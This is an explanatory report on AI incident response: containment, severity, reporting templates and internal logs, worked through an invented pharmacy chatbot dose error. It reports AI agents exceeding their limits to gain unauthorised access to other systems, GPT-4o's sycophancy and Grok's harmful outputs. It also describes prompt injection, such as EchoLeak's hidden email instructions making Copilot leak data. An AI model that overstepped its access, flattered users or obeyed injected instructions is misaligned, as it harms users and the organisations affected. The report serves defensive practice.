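One person should be in command in both kinds of incident. The incident commander doesn't have to know the most about the model, but has to gather what the experts know and make the decisions. OpenAI and the families suing it still disagree about who decided not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account. A named commander would make such disputes less likely.

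The team also acts to stop the harm before it knows the cause, by disabling a feature, adding a filter or slowing down access while it investigates. If a chatbot has told a parent to give a toddler a dangerous dose of painkiller, the team can block questions about children's doses while engineers check the model, the prompt and the document search.

Microsoft wants staff to feel safe raising an alarm early, because a delay can do much more harm than a false alarm. This is true inside a company, where a false alarm might waste half an hour of a colleague's time, but less true of a referral to the police, which needs a higher threshold.

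The last practice to carry over from security response is open communication. Microsoft advises telling people what the company knows, what it suspects and what it is doing about each. In its experience, people can tolerate a problem but not uncertainty about whether anyone is in control.

### Where harm needs a different response

Security teams sort incidents by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a dangerous answer from an AI product may affect none of these. If the incident form has no suitable category, staff will choose "other". A pattern of forty complaints about wrong medication doses could then go unnoticed among complaints about slow replies and billing. Microsoft recommends adding categories for unsafe content, manipulation of the model, exposure of training data and misuse through ordinary language. More categories make sorting harder, so staff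 need training to use them consistently.

Severity depends more on who is affected than it does in security response. Security teams often judge a data breach partly by the number of stolen records, but a count can mislead when the harm comes from what a model tells people. If a chatbot gives 10,000 users the wrong release date for a film and five parents the wrong dose for a child, the five wrong doses are far more urgent. Microsoft suggests weighing the subject, the people affected, the nature of the content and the potential for misuse, but it offers no formula and accepts that staff must use judgement. A company can make those judgements more consistent by writing down a few worked examples in advance.

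A harm may have more than one cause. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each harmless alone, had together made GPT-4o sycophantic. Microsoft warns that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without tracing the harm to a single defect, and that teams shouldn't hold up the response until they are certain of the cause. A team therefore needs to be able to close an incident with a list of likely causes, the evidence for each, and good reason to think the harm has stopped.

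Microsoft overstates the difference between AI and security incidents when it writes that the root cause of an AI incident is "not a line of code". Anthropic eventually traced a decline in the quality of its models' answers to a routing error, a wrong setting and a compiler bug, and xAI blamed three lines of instructions for Grok's antisemitic posts. If Anthropic had attributed the decline to the unpredictability of language models, it might never have found these faults. The team can lift the emergency measures before it knows the cause, but somebody should keep looking for it.

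Speed matters more than in security response because a model can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate for Grok works out at about 11,000 sexualised images an hour, so Grok would produce about 22,000 more during a two-hour meeting about whether to switch off the image editor. The commander therefore needs advance permission to switch features off, and the team needs software to find the other harmful outputs, because people can't review them quickly enough.

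A fix for an AI harm is also harder to confirm. After closing a hole in a website, a security team can repeat the attack and see it fail. A chatbot may have answered the same question safely most of the time even before the fix, so one safe answer afterward doesn't show that the fix worked. Microsoft therefore relies on repeated tests under varied conditions and continued monitoring. Some conventional bugs also come and go, but intermittent failures are normal for generative models.

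Finally, the work can harm the people who do it. Grok's images or a user's messages about suicide are far more distressing to investigate than a server log, and tired or distressed responders make worse decisions. Microsoft recommends planned rotations, regular breaks, peer mentoring and borrowing methods from content moderation teams, which have long dealt with this problem. Some teams use visual puzzles or similar activities during breaks to reduce the effect of disturbing images. Rotations leave fewer people working at any moment, so a company that expects long incidents has to train more responders than a single shift needs.

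### The three stages and the watch periods

Microsoft divides the response into three stages. The right-hand column applies them to the invented painkiller case.

| Stage | Time allowed | What Microsoft does | What it could mean for the painkiller answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the active harm | First hour | Blocks known bad inputs, applies filters, restricts access | The chatbot declines all questions about children's medicines |
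| Widen the measures | Next 24 hours | Uses software to look for related cases and extends the measures to them | The team finds wrong doses for other medicines, and questions with misspelt names that got past the block |
| Fix the source | Days or weeks | Updates classifiers, adjusts the model, changes the wider system | Engineers correct the document search, which had been fetching the leaflet for adults |

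The team should be able to take at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without knowing the cause. A company can check this before a release by declaring a practice incident and timing how long it takes to switch off the feature in a test copy of the product. If the only person who can switch it off is asleep or on holiday, the company finds out without users being harmed.

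Response time is measured from when somebody declares an incident, which can be long after the harm begins. In April 2025, users complained about ChatGPT's flattery from the start of a rollout on a Thursday, and OpenAI first changed the system prompt late on the Sunday. If OpenAI had declared an incident that Sunday evening, it could have met a one-hour limit even though users had been getting sycophantic answers for three days. A company judging its own speed should therefore also measure the time from the first complaint to the declaration.

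The first measures, such as lists of blocked words, are usually crude. These lists help for a few hours, but Microsoft calls them a losing proposition as a permanent solution because people learn to get around them. For example, after X stopped Grok from putting women in bikinis, Grok still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The second stage is meant to catch such variants. In this stage, Microsoft uses AI to examine far more outputs than its staff could read and to summarise the discussion so that responders can spend their time making decisions.

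A crude block can also stop too much. Parents who can't ask about children's medicines may guess or trust a less reliable source. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that a company that can't tell how far an incident reaches may suspend its whole system unnecessarily. The second stage is a good time to narrow the block as well as to widen it. If the wrong doses all come from one leaflet, the chatbot could go back to answering questions about other medicines.

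After each stage, the team enters a watch period, when it keeps testing and monitoring to see whether the measures hold. Microsoft wants explicit criteria for ending this period but doesn't recommend a length. The right length depends on how often the fault appeared and how often people ask the question. If the chatbot used to give the dangerous dose once in 1,000 answers, the team needs about 3,000 safe answers in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is now lower. That takes six days if 500 parents ask each day. If only 50 ask, it takes 60 days, so a fixed watch period of one week would be far too short.

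Testers can speed this up by asking the question themselves, though they may not phrase it as a worried parent would. Someone also has to decide which answers were safe. If a safety classifier missed the dangerous dose the first time, it will probably miss it again when used to count safe answers, so a pharmacist should check at least a sample.

### Who else joins the response

Under Microsoft's guide, incident response involves staff from security, engineering, legal, ethics, communications and customer support. They should set up communication channels before an incident and hold at least one practice exercise a year on an AI-specific problem, such as a new type of harm or a cause nobody can identify. The commander may also need experts from outside the company. For example, engineers can check whether the chatbot gave a certain dose, but they can't reliably judge whether it is dangerous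 for an 11-kilogram child.

Some evidence supports involving so many people. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 entries from the three public incident collections, each represented by one news article, and used a language model to extract the reported responses. They started from an existing list of technical and organisational measures but had to add four categories: corrections and restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. In each collection, between 77% and 81% of the entries they could classify included at least one of these four, so an engineering team could not have handled most of those incidents alone.

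These figures probably exaggerate how often an ordinary incident needs lawyers, because newspapers are more likely to cover a failure that leads to a lawsuit. The responses also include those of regulators and courts. Popchanovska and colleagues did not measure whether any response worked, but they argue that denial can prolong harm by delaying feedback that regulators, courts and the public need. Communications staff should therefore learn the facts from the responders before they speak. Otherwise, they may make statements like Anthropic's early replies about Claude Code in 2026, which implied that users were largely to blame.

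Customer support staff may be the first to hear of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues point out that developers and deployers may be unable to detect some harms, especially those spread thinly across many people, unless the people affected report them. A support worker who sees three similar complaints about doses needs to know how to reach the incident commander directly.

### What Microsoft's incident records show

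The best data on how such incidents are discovered also come from Microsoft. Chen and colleagues used the company's internal records to compare hundreds of thousands of resolved incidents in its generative AI cloud services, from June 2020 to February 2024, with the same number of incidents in its other cloud services.

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
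| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in units Microsoft does not disclose | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Monitors missed more of the generative AI incidents than of other incidents and raised more false alarms, and engineers took about 70% longer to bring the generative AI incidents under control. This was partly because the services were new. Almost half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The gap may have narrowed since February 2024, as the services and their monitors have matured.

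Most of these incidents were also operational failures rather than cases of harm. Chen and colleagues read a smaller set of serious incidents by hand and sorted them by main symptom. About half (49.8%) involved slow or unreliable service, and 35.7% involved failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output, including the 3.8% in which a content filter malfunctioned. The study is therefore good evidence that Microsoft's monitors missed many faults in these services, but only indirect evidence about dangerous answers. Its data also come from a single company.

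The same records support Microsoft's advice to contain an incident before explaining it. Bugs in code caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% of the incidents by changing code. They preferred quicker measures such as rollback, which resolved 15.2%. But the records also give further reason to doubt that ordinary causes are rare in AI incidents, since infrastructure, configuration and code together caused 73% of the serious ones.

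To detect harm earlier, Microsoft recommends watching for unusual output patterns, sudden increases in complaints, changes in safety classifier confidence, and unexpected behaviour after an update. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice because the guide directs readers to its own products: Azure Monitor for collecting these signals, Security Copilot for detection and Microsoft Sentinel for the watch period. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* describes a further guide, from June 2026, on investigations in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI.

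The interest doesn't make the advice wrong, and Chen and colleagues' figures suggest the gap in monitoring was real. But much of the procedure needs no special product. A clinic with a small chatbot can name an incident commander, practise switching the chatbot off and have somebody read the complaints every morning. It might reasonably do all this before paying for software to track classifier confidence.

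### Two frameworks that start from security

Few of these procedures have been tested in published research. One exception is a response framework for generative AI, published in the Journal of Cybersecurity and Privacy in 2026, which covers six recurring types of incident and follows the third revision of NIST's guide. Tuscano and Disso, who developed it, tried it in simulated incidents and asked security practitioners from universities, finance and technology to review it.

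The reviewers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two people sorted incidents into six equally common types, a kappa of 0.88 would mean that they agreed about 90% of the time, compared with about 17% by chance. The framework also scored 86.4 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, for which the average is about 68, and incidents were resolved faster than with the baseline procedures.

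This is decent evidence that practitioners can understand and use the framework, but weak evidence that it would reduce harm in a real incident. Reviewers can agree on a classification and still choose the wrong response, and a simulation doesn't include frightened users or an executive who wants to keep the product running. The incidents that motivated the work are also weighted towards attacks, such as data theft and prompts that give an attacker extra privileges, though they include the spread of misinformation.

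The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) focuses even more on security. The coalition, which works under the standards organisation OASIS, wrote it mainly to help defenders limit the damage when somebody exploits an AI system. The framework's summary mentions biased and harmful outputs, and one of its incident types, in which harmless prompts trigger harmful output, could include the painkiller answer. But all six of its sample playbooks, each with step-by-step instructions for one type of incident, deal with attacks. These include poisoned training data, malicious instructions hidden in documents, false memories planted in an AI agent and stolen cloud credentials.

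A team dealing with harm can still borrow a good deal from it. The coalition is more specific than Microsoft about how to contain a problem in different kinds of product:

- If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, the team can reset its memory.
- If it searches a collection of documents, the team can isolate the suspect source.
- If it can operate other software, the team can disable those tools.

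In an example the coalition also gives of how to divide responsibility, the incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline, an AI engineer carries it out, the lawyers are consulted beforehand and the communications staff are told. This division is clear, but consulting lawyers could easily take up the first hour. A company could avoid that delay by agreeing with its lawyers in advance on the kinds of harm for which the commander may act without asking them.

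Two of the coalition's steps would work badly for the painkiller answer. Its triage begins by confirming that a security incident occurred, and a team that followed this literally might close the case because nobody attacked anything. The coalition also advises making forensic copies before containment so that the response doesn't destroy evidence. This makes sense for tracking an intruder, but while a chatbot is still advising parents, the team should block the answers at once and rely on automatically saved records.

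### One process or two

Companies can extend their security process to cover harm, as Microsoft does, or set up a separate one. Many experts favour extending the security process. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda that draws on the views of more than 20 specialists, describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised. It recommends adapting proven security practice and developing new methods only where AI's risks require them. Japan AISI also proposes adding to existing frameworks, although it finds they don't adequately cover problems unique to AI.

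Using a single process for security and AI incidents is practical because a large company's security team is probably already on call at night and used to working under a commander. A stronger reason is that nobody may know at first what kind of incident it is. A dangerous dose could come from a badly chosen leaflet or from one that somebody deliberately altered. With two processes, whoever receives the complaint has to guess the cause to send it to the right team. Chen and colleagues found that even within a single process, 14.3% of the AI incidents reported by people had to move from one team to another.

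The distinction is even harder to draw for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These were security breaches for the organisations affected, but for the developers the problem was how their own models had behaved. Both Anthropic and Microsoft have told NIST that existing definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

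The case for separating harm response from security response starts with their different purposes. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that security protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, while safety protects outsiders from the AI system. The operator is typically the victim of a security incident, but in a harm incident the victim is someone else and the operator may have caused the harm. Security staff have learned to look for an intruder and to keep quiet until they understand what happened, which may be the wrong approach when users urgently need a warning.

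Attackers may also be involved in only a small share of AI incidents. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95% of which were unintentional. The incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before ChatGPT, and the unintentional share is probably lower now that anyone can ask a chatbot for a phishing email or a fake image. The analysis may also have missed attacks that companies kept out of the news. Even so, a process built around attackers would have been a poor fit for most of the incidents it covered.

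NIST plans to write two sets of guidance. One will update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI systems, and the other will cover misuse and malfunction, with a focus on harm to national security and public safety. NIST's examples of malfunction include sycophancy and chatbots that encourage delusions or self-harm. It divided the group discussions at its May 2026 workshop between the same two topics.

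One organisation can follow both sets of guidance, however. In *Expect the unexpected*, a presentation at that workshop, Kumakaw describes how Google's crisis managers handle incidents. Kumakaw distinguishes three kinds: security incidents, which affect the system; AI incidents, which concern what the model produces; and security incidents in which AI makes a familiar attack larger. In each case, one person leads the response, keeps a single shared record of the facts and coordinates the different teams.

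Google's arrangement seems the best of these for most companies. Every complaint goes to the same place and one commander takes charge, but the instructions for a stolen database differ from those for a dangerous answer. Staff don't have to guess the cause at the start, and a small company can afford the arrangement. The main risk is that security staff give harm a low priority because it looks unfamiliar. Severity ratings that reflect who is affected would help, as would having someone with safety experience on call. Real incidents provide little evidence to settle the question, and *AI Security Priorities* recommends testing playbooks in studies and exercises before companies adopt them widely.

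Users in danger are an exception. Reviewing their conversations is daily casework about individual people, and switching off a feature would rarely make them safer. This work needs its own trained team, with access to clinicians and rules for protecting privacy and dealing with the police. The team should call in the incident commander when it suspects from its cases that the product is at fault, for example if ChatGPT has begun to give harmful answers late in long conversations.

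## The 2026 incident report template: what a log should record

Incident responders can share one record only if they agree on what belongs in it. In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues published a form for reporting AI incidents, with guidelines on what companies should monitor to fill it in. They offer both as starting points. The form is for reports to an outside body, such as a regulator, so a company's own log needs nearly everything on the form and much more.

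An incident log should record the version of the AI application, the severity of the incident and its cause. Public databases are a poor model for this. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, found that neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC had a field for any of the three. Outsiders can rarely get these details from a news article, but the company can get them directly.

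In an invented case, a pharmacy chain is testing a chatbot with its staff before offering it to customers. A parent at the counter asks how much painkiller syrup to give a two-year-old, and a shop assistant types the question into the chatbot. The syrup comes in two strengths, and the parent has the stronger one. The chatbot answers 7.5 ml, which is right for the weaker syrup but about twice the correct dose of the stronger. A pharmacist reads the screen and corrects the answer before the parent hears it. When engineers replay the question 200 times, the chatbot makes the same mistake six times.

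### The fields of the template

The first fields identify the report. The reporter marks it as initial, follow-up or final. The outside body that receives the initial report gives it a number, and later reports on the same incident include that number. The reporter also gives a name, an affiliation, contact details and a role, such as developer, deployer or user. The role helps readers judge the rest of the report, because a pharmacist using the product, for example, knows what was on the screen but probably not which model produced it.

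The form then has a start date, a detection date and an end date. The time between the first two shows how long the fault went unnoticed, and Sidhu and colleagues want companies to set a target for the average. They define the end date as the day the system returned to normal. This is clearer than the European Commission's form, where "end date" could mean the day of the fix or the day the harm stopped. But if the pharmacy blocks all answers about children's doses within half an hour and then spends nine days on a fix, the form will make the danger look nine days long. An internal log should record both the day the harm stopped and the day the system returned to normal.

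The log should next describe what the system did or failed to do, without explaining why. For example, it should say "The chatbot answered 7.5 ml; the correct volume was 3.6 ml", not "The chatbot hallucinated a dose". The second wording leads engineers to look for a fault in the model when the document search may have fetched the wrong leaflet.

For each system involved, the reporter gives the model's name, version, type and release date, and its intended and actual uses. The reporter also records how independently the system acts, which tools it can operate, and any known limitations or safeguards. The difference between intended and actual use often matters. For example, the pharmacy may have meant the chatbot to help staff search leaflets, while assistants were using it to answer customers. The safeguards field shows whether the pharmacist caught the mistake through a required check or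 by chance while walking past.

The form has fields for who was affected and how, with separate counts for users and non-users. In the pharmacy example, the pharmacy assistant is a user and the child is a non-user. The reporter also ticks one or more types of harm, such as physical, psychological, financial or a violation of privacy. This part of the form has no rating for severity and no way to mark harm as potential, so a tick beside "physical harm" could mean that a child was poisoned or that a pharmacist caught the error in time. An internal log should record severity and whether the harm was actual or potential.

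The suspected causes come last. The reporter describes them and ticks any that apply from a list that includes data, the model, the wider system, user behaviour, policy gaps and "unknown". Sidhu and colleagues prefer such prompts to an open question about "likely causality", which may produce vague answers.

For dates, numbers of people and economic damage, the reporter marks the value as known, estimated or unknown. Without these labels, a zero is ambiguous. If the pharmacy writes that the chatbot harmed no children, the pharmacy may have spoken to every family or may have received no complaints. The next person to work on the report can also see from an "unknown" what they still need to find out.

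Reports come in stages because the facts emerge over time. On the first day, the pharmacy knows what the chatbot answered, but not why it gave that answer or how many other parents got a wrong dose. If the pharmacy had to find the cause before reporting, the regulator might hear nothing for weeks. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* suggests phased reporting for severe incidents, since an early notice lets an authority decide whether to step in while the company keeps investigating. The company should keep each version of the report on file. OpenAI called its account of GPT-4o's sycophancy an early assessment, and anyone judging its decisions that week would need to know what it believed at the time.

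### What the OECD, CSET and Commission forms add

Perset and colleagues, working for the OECD, collected 88 possible criteria from four existing sources and kept 29. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the system's link to the incident, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date and the name of the system are optional. That is sensible when members of the public submit reports, since they may know neither, but engineers could do little with a report that lacks both.

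*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sets out components for a mandatory incident report. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), covers systems that EU law classes as high-risk. In November 2025, the Commission published a separate form for general-purpose models with systemic risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* (2025).

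| Form | Details the other three leave out | What the pharmacy might write |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Steps to reproduce the incident; how widely the system is deployed | Repeat the question 200 times on the same build; small pilot |
| CSET | Whether the harm can be undone; how often it occurs; whether people could challenge or refuse the output | An overdose may do lasting damage; 3% of replays; the parent did not know a chatbot was involved |
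| Commission | When the company realised it had to report; when the next report is due; whether its risk assessment still holds | No duty identified; 10 September; no, because it ignored medicines sold in two strengths |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Whether dates and numbers are known, estimated or unknown; how many non-users were affected | Start date estimated; two children at risk |

The OECD's steps to reproduce are the most useful addition for engineers. The steps have to allow for randomness, because someone who asked the pharmacy chatbot the question once would have a 97% chance of getting a correct answer.

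CSET's question about whether people could refuse or correct the output helps in judging severity. A wrong dose on a pharmacist's screen is less dangerous than the same dose read aloud to a parent who assumes it came from a pharmacist. CSET also asks for the model card and datasheet, which describe a model's design, testing and training data. A pharmacy that bought its model would have to get these from the developer.

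The Commission's form counts affected users but has no separate count of other people. In the pharmacy example, it would count the one assistant but none of the children. Unlike the others, the form usefully allows a final report to conclude that the incident was not reportable, but the company must then explain why. OpenAI's decision not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account needed that kind of explanation. The form also states that submitting it is not an admission that the system failed or caused the incident, which should make companies less afraid to report early.

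A company would soon resent having to fill in all four forms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns of reporting fatigue when separate processes require the same information, and recommends simpler electronic forms. The company can reduce some of the repeated work itself by keeping one detailed log and using software to copy the relevant fields into each outside form.

### What an internal log needs as well

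An outside report should contain enough for a regulator to understand an incident and decide whether to investigate. The internal log also has to help engineers find the cause and let managers check that the fix worked.

| Record | What to keep | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Both sides of the conversation and the final text sent to the model | Investigators in OpenAI's Florida case could not see ChatGPT's replies |
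| Configuration | Versions of the model, prompt, classifiers, documents and software, plus the settings for random choice | Engineers replay the question on a different system and see nothing wrong |
| Change history | Every dated change, including routine maintenance | Anthropic did not at first suspect its load-balancing change |
| Containment | Each step, its time and whether it worked | Nobody notices that a block covers only one app, as with Grok |
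| Decisions | Who decided, on what evidence and why, including decisions to do nothing | OpenAI and the families suing it dispute who made the decision |
| Replay results | Number of attempts, number of errors and the exact setup | One safe answer closes the case |
| Proof of the fix | The same tests run again, with enough attempts | The fault returns at a lower rate and nobody sees it |
| New test | A link to the test that later versions must take | A later update brings the fault back |

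Sidhu and colleagues cover much of the technical part in their monitoring guidelines. They want the change history to include changes to safety measures, changes to the tools a system can use, and approvals to deploy. They also want a record of outside evidence, such as user complaints and news coverage.

Replays can confirm a complaint, estimate the error rate and help find the cause. Six errors in 200 replays is 3%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. To look for the cause, engineers change one thing and replay again. Suppose they bypass the document search, give the chatbot the correct leaflet directly and get 200 correct answers. If the error rate were still 3%, that result would happen only about once in 440 tries, so the search is very probably at fault.

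Showing that the fix worked takes more attempts. After 200 correct answers from the repaired chatbot, the error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, so the team should aim for about 3,000, as with the painkiller answer. The replays should include different wordings, because a fix may work for the assistant's exact sentence but fail when a parent misspells the syrup's name.

With the new test, the lesson no longer depends on anyone remembering it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends explicit routines for using what staff observe in use to update evaluations, interfaces, policies and guidance. The pharmacy's test should include questions about other medicines sold in more than one strength, not just one question about the syrup, because the same search could confuse those as well.

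### Records for AI agents

AI agents operate other software, so a record of the conversation may not show what they did. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the causes of agent incidents into three kinds, based on methods for investigating human error:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training data, its system prompt or its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools.
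- Contextual factors belong to the situation, such as vague instructions, a broken tool or a web page with malicious text.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent handled the task. It may overlook information, misunderstand it, choose a bad plan or carry out a good one incorrectly.

"Cognitive" describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind. Cognitive errors come last in the chain of causes, after the system and the context have made them possible, so an investigator who stops at "the agent misunderstood" has probably missed earlier causes.

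Suppose the pharmacy also has an agent that reorders stock, and it buys 400 bottles of the stronger syrup instead of the weaker one. The order looks the same whatever the cause, so the investigator needs other records to choose between explanations.

| Possible explanation | Kind of cause | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffolding cut the strength off the end of the product name | System | What went into and came out of that code; its change log |
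| The supplier's stock service failed and returned an old list | Contextual | The tool's response, error codes and version |
| A web page contained hidden instructions to buy the stronger syrup | Contextual | The full text of the page as the agent received it |
| The agent had the right information and chose the wrong bottle | Cognitive | The complete input, the model's written reasoning and the order |

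The model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, can point to any of the three kinds of cause. Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. If the agent wrote that the weaker syrup was out of stock, the investigator should check what the stock service returned.

An agent's actions are harder to replay than a chatbot's answers. The supplier's website may have changed since the incident, and repeating the order could buy another 400 bottles. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to record the state of a tool before, during and after the agent uses it, including the contents of a shopping cart. Engineers can then rebuild the situation in a test copy.

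EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, shows how little outsiders can learn about the cause of an incident from public advisories. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the advisories that Copilot's filters had missed both the malicious email and the leak, but not whether the model had misclassified the hidden commands as the user's request or had classified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These faults may need different fixes, and Microsoft would need the activity logs to tell which one had occurred.

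Ezell and colleagues think an incident report needs only some of this information. It should give the exact version, the tools, any settings that are harmless to disclose and a redacted activity log. The company should keep the complete logs and share them if investigators ask.

### A complete record for the pharmacy chatbot

The record below is invented, including the doses, so nobody should use them as medical advice. It shows the log on 18 September 2026. The pharmacy could send the first part to an outside body.

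| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report | PH-014, final. Initial report 8 September; follow-up 10 September |
| Reporter | Duty pharmacist, for the deployer |
| Start | 3 September, the earliest wrong answer found (estimated) |
| Detection | 8 September, 2:12 p.m. (known) |
| End | Danger ended 8 September, 2:41 p.m.; normal service resumed 17 September (both known) |
| Observed behaviour | Asked about a 50 mg/ml syrup for a 12 kg child, the chatbot answered 7.5 ml. The correct volume was 3.6 ml |
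| System | Pharmacy chatbot, pilot build 0.9.3, using a model from an outside developer |
| Intended use | Helping staff find information in product leaflets |
| Actual use | An assistant was answering a customer at the counter |
| Safeguards | The rule that a pharmacist checks every dose worked. The safety classifier did not flag the answer |
| People affected | Two children at risk, on 3 and 8 September (estimated); none harmed (known since 10 September) |
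| Harm type and severity | Physical, potential only. Near miss, high severity |
| Causes | The search sometimes ignored the strength of the syrup. Nobody had tested medicines sold in two strengths |

The second part stays inside the company.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Full exchange, system prompt, search query and retrieved leaflet, in restricted storage |
| Configuration | Prompt version 12; leaflets of 28 August; model version and random-choice settings saved with the build |
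| Change history | 27 August: the model began to shorten users' questions into search queries |
| Containment | 8 September, 2:41 p.m.: incident commander blocked all answers about children's doses |
| Search for other cases | 96 earlier answers about children's doses checked; one more wrong, on 3 September. The pharmacy phoned the four customers who had bought the syrup that day, and all the children were well |
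| Decisions | Commander, 8 September: block all children's medicines, because the extent is unknown. Pharmacy director, 10 September: no public warning, because only staff can use the chatbot and the pharmacy has reached every family at risk |
| Replay results | Build 0.9.3: 6 wrong out of 200, all after a query that left out the strength. With the correct leaflet supplied: 0 out of 200 |
| Fix | 14 September: every query includes the strength, and the chatbot asks for it if the user has not given it |
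| Proof of the fix | 3,000 replays in 30 wordings, none wrong. Software compared the volumes, and a pharmacist checked 150 |
| New test | "Two strengths": 60 questions about 20 medicines, run after every change |
| Still open | Customers' own wording is untested. Release to the public goes to the release gate |

The 8 September report would have looked quite different, because the pharmacy did not yet know the cause, the start date or whether any child had been harmed. The assistant on duty on 3 September could not remember what the parent had been told, so the entry that later read "none harmed" stayed "unknown" until somebody phoned the customers. If one of the children had fallen ill, the near miss would have become an incident, and the director would have had to reconsider the decision about a public warning.

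The record also shows why the cause was easy to miss. Shortening the questions was sensible and usually improved the search. Because the model's output is partly random, the model dropped the strength from the question only occasionally. When it did, the answer was fluent and would have been correct for a different bottle.

### Whether to log near misses

The pharmacy spent ten days on a mistake that hurt nobody, and a manager could fairly ask whether that was a good use of limited staff time. A log full of harmless errors can also make a serious one hard to find. Lawyers may worry because a written record of a near miss is evidence that the company knew of a danger. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can discourage organisations from documenting incidents thoroughly.

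The main argument for logging near misses is that they are much more common than harmful events, so they offer more to learn from. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows whether the ratio is similar for chatbots. If it were even 50 to one, a company that logged only harmful events would miss 50 near misses for each event it recorded.

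Near misses can also show which safeguards work. In the pharmacy, the pharmacist caught a problem that the classifier missed. The company learned that it would lose its best safeguard at launch, because customers would be using the chatbot at home without a pharmacist.

Dixon and Frase would require companies to report near misses to an outside body but would keep hazard reporting voluntary, because the number of hazard reports could overwhelm the system. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares governments on whether their reporting arrangements explicitly cover near misses.

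Volume can also overwhelm the internal log of a large service, where classifiers may block thousands of answers a day. The level of detail recorded should therefore depend on the event. A near miss should get a full record if a person or luck prevented the harm, or if the possible harm was serious and the fault is new. For a familiar fault that a safeguard blocked as designed, a running count is enough, provided somebody investigates when it passes a set limit. When the same fault recurs, staff can add to the existing record, so that 40 wrong doses from one cause lead to a single investigation.

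A company should test its sorting rule before relying on it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied eight escalation criteria to ten AI incidents to see whether the criteria would catch the cases they were meant for. A company can do the same with its own past cases. OpenAI, for example, could check whether its rule would have required a record of the puzzling emails Altman received in March 2025, before anyone had called the problem sycophancy.

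The template only works if people report incidents. Fear of blame is a major reason staff don't, and it persists even when reports are anonymous. The best-known solution is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it instead of the aviation regulator and removes identifying details. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. A similar system for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective.

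The railway example suggests that people need both protection from blame and evidence that their reports lead to something. The pharmacy could tell the assistant what it found and which test it added. It should also avoid rewarding managers for a low number of near misses, since the easiest way to lower the number is to stop recording near misses.

Customers' complaints also need to reach the log. In a European Commission poll cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. If AI products follow the same pattern, a pharmacy that uses a model will hear about most wrong doses before the model's developer does, so it needs an agreed way to pass those reports on. Yet Sidhu and colleagues found that only six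 of 11 AI developers explicitly described a reporting channel in their published safety frameworks.

### How long to keep conversations

The guidelines that recommend recording inputs and outputs also advise companies to avoid collecting health data unless it is essential. Almost everything people tell a pharmacy chatbot is health data. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and leave each organisation to balance the two according to the risk, the law and what is technically possible.

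The argument for keeping conversations a long time is that harm can take weeks to surface. Anthropic's routing fault began on 5 August 2025, and the company began rolling out a fix on 4 September. A strict 30-day limit would have required deleting the first bad answers just as the rollout started. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* lists the survival of a record as one of the steps required before an incident can reach a public database.

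The argument for deleting conversation logs quickly is that almost none will matter to an investigation, but any of them could embarrass or endanger someone if leaked. People who expect the company to keep their words for years may also stop asking about pregnancy, addiction or suicide, and some would miss useful advice.

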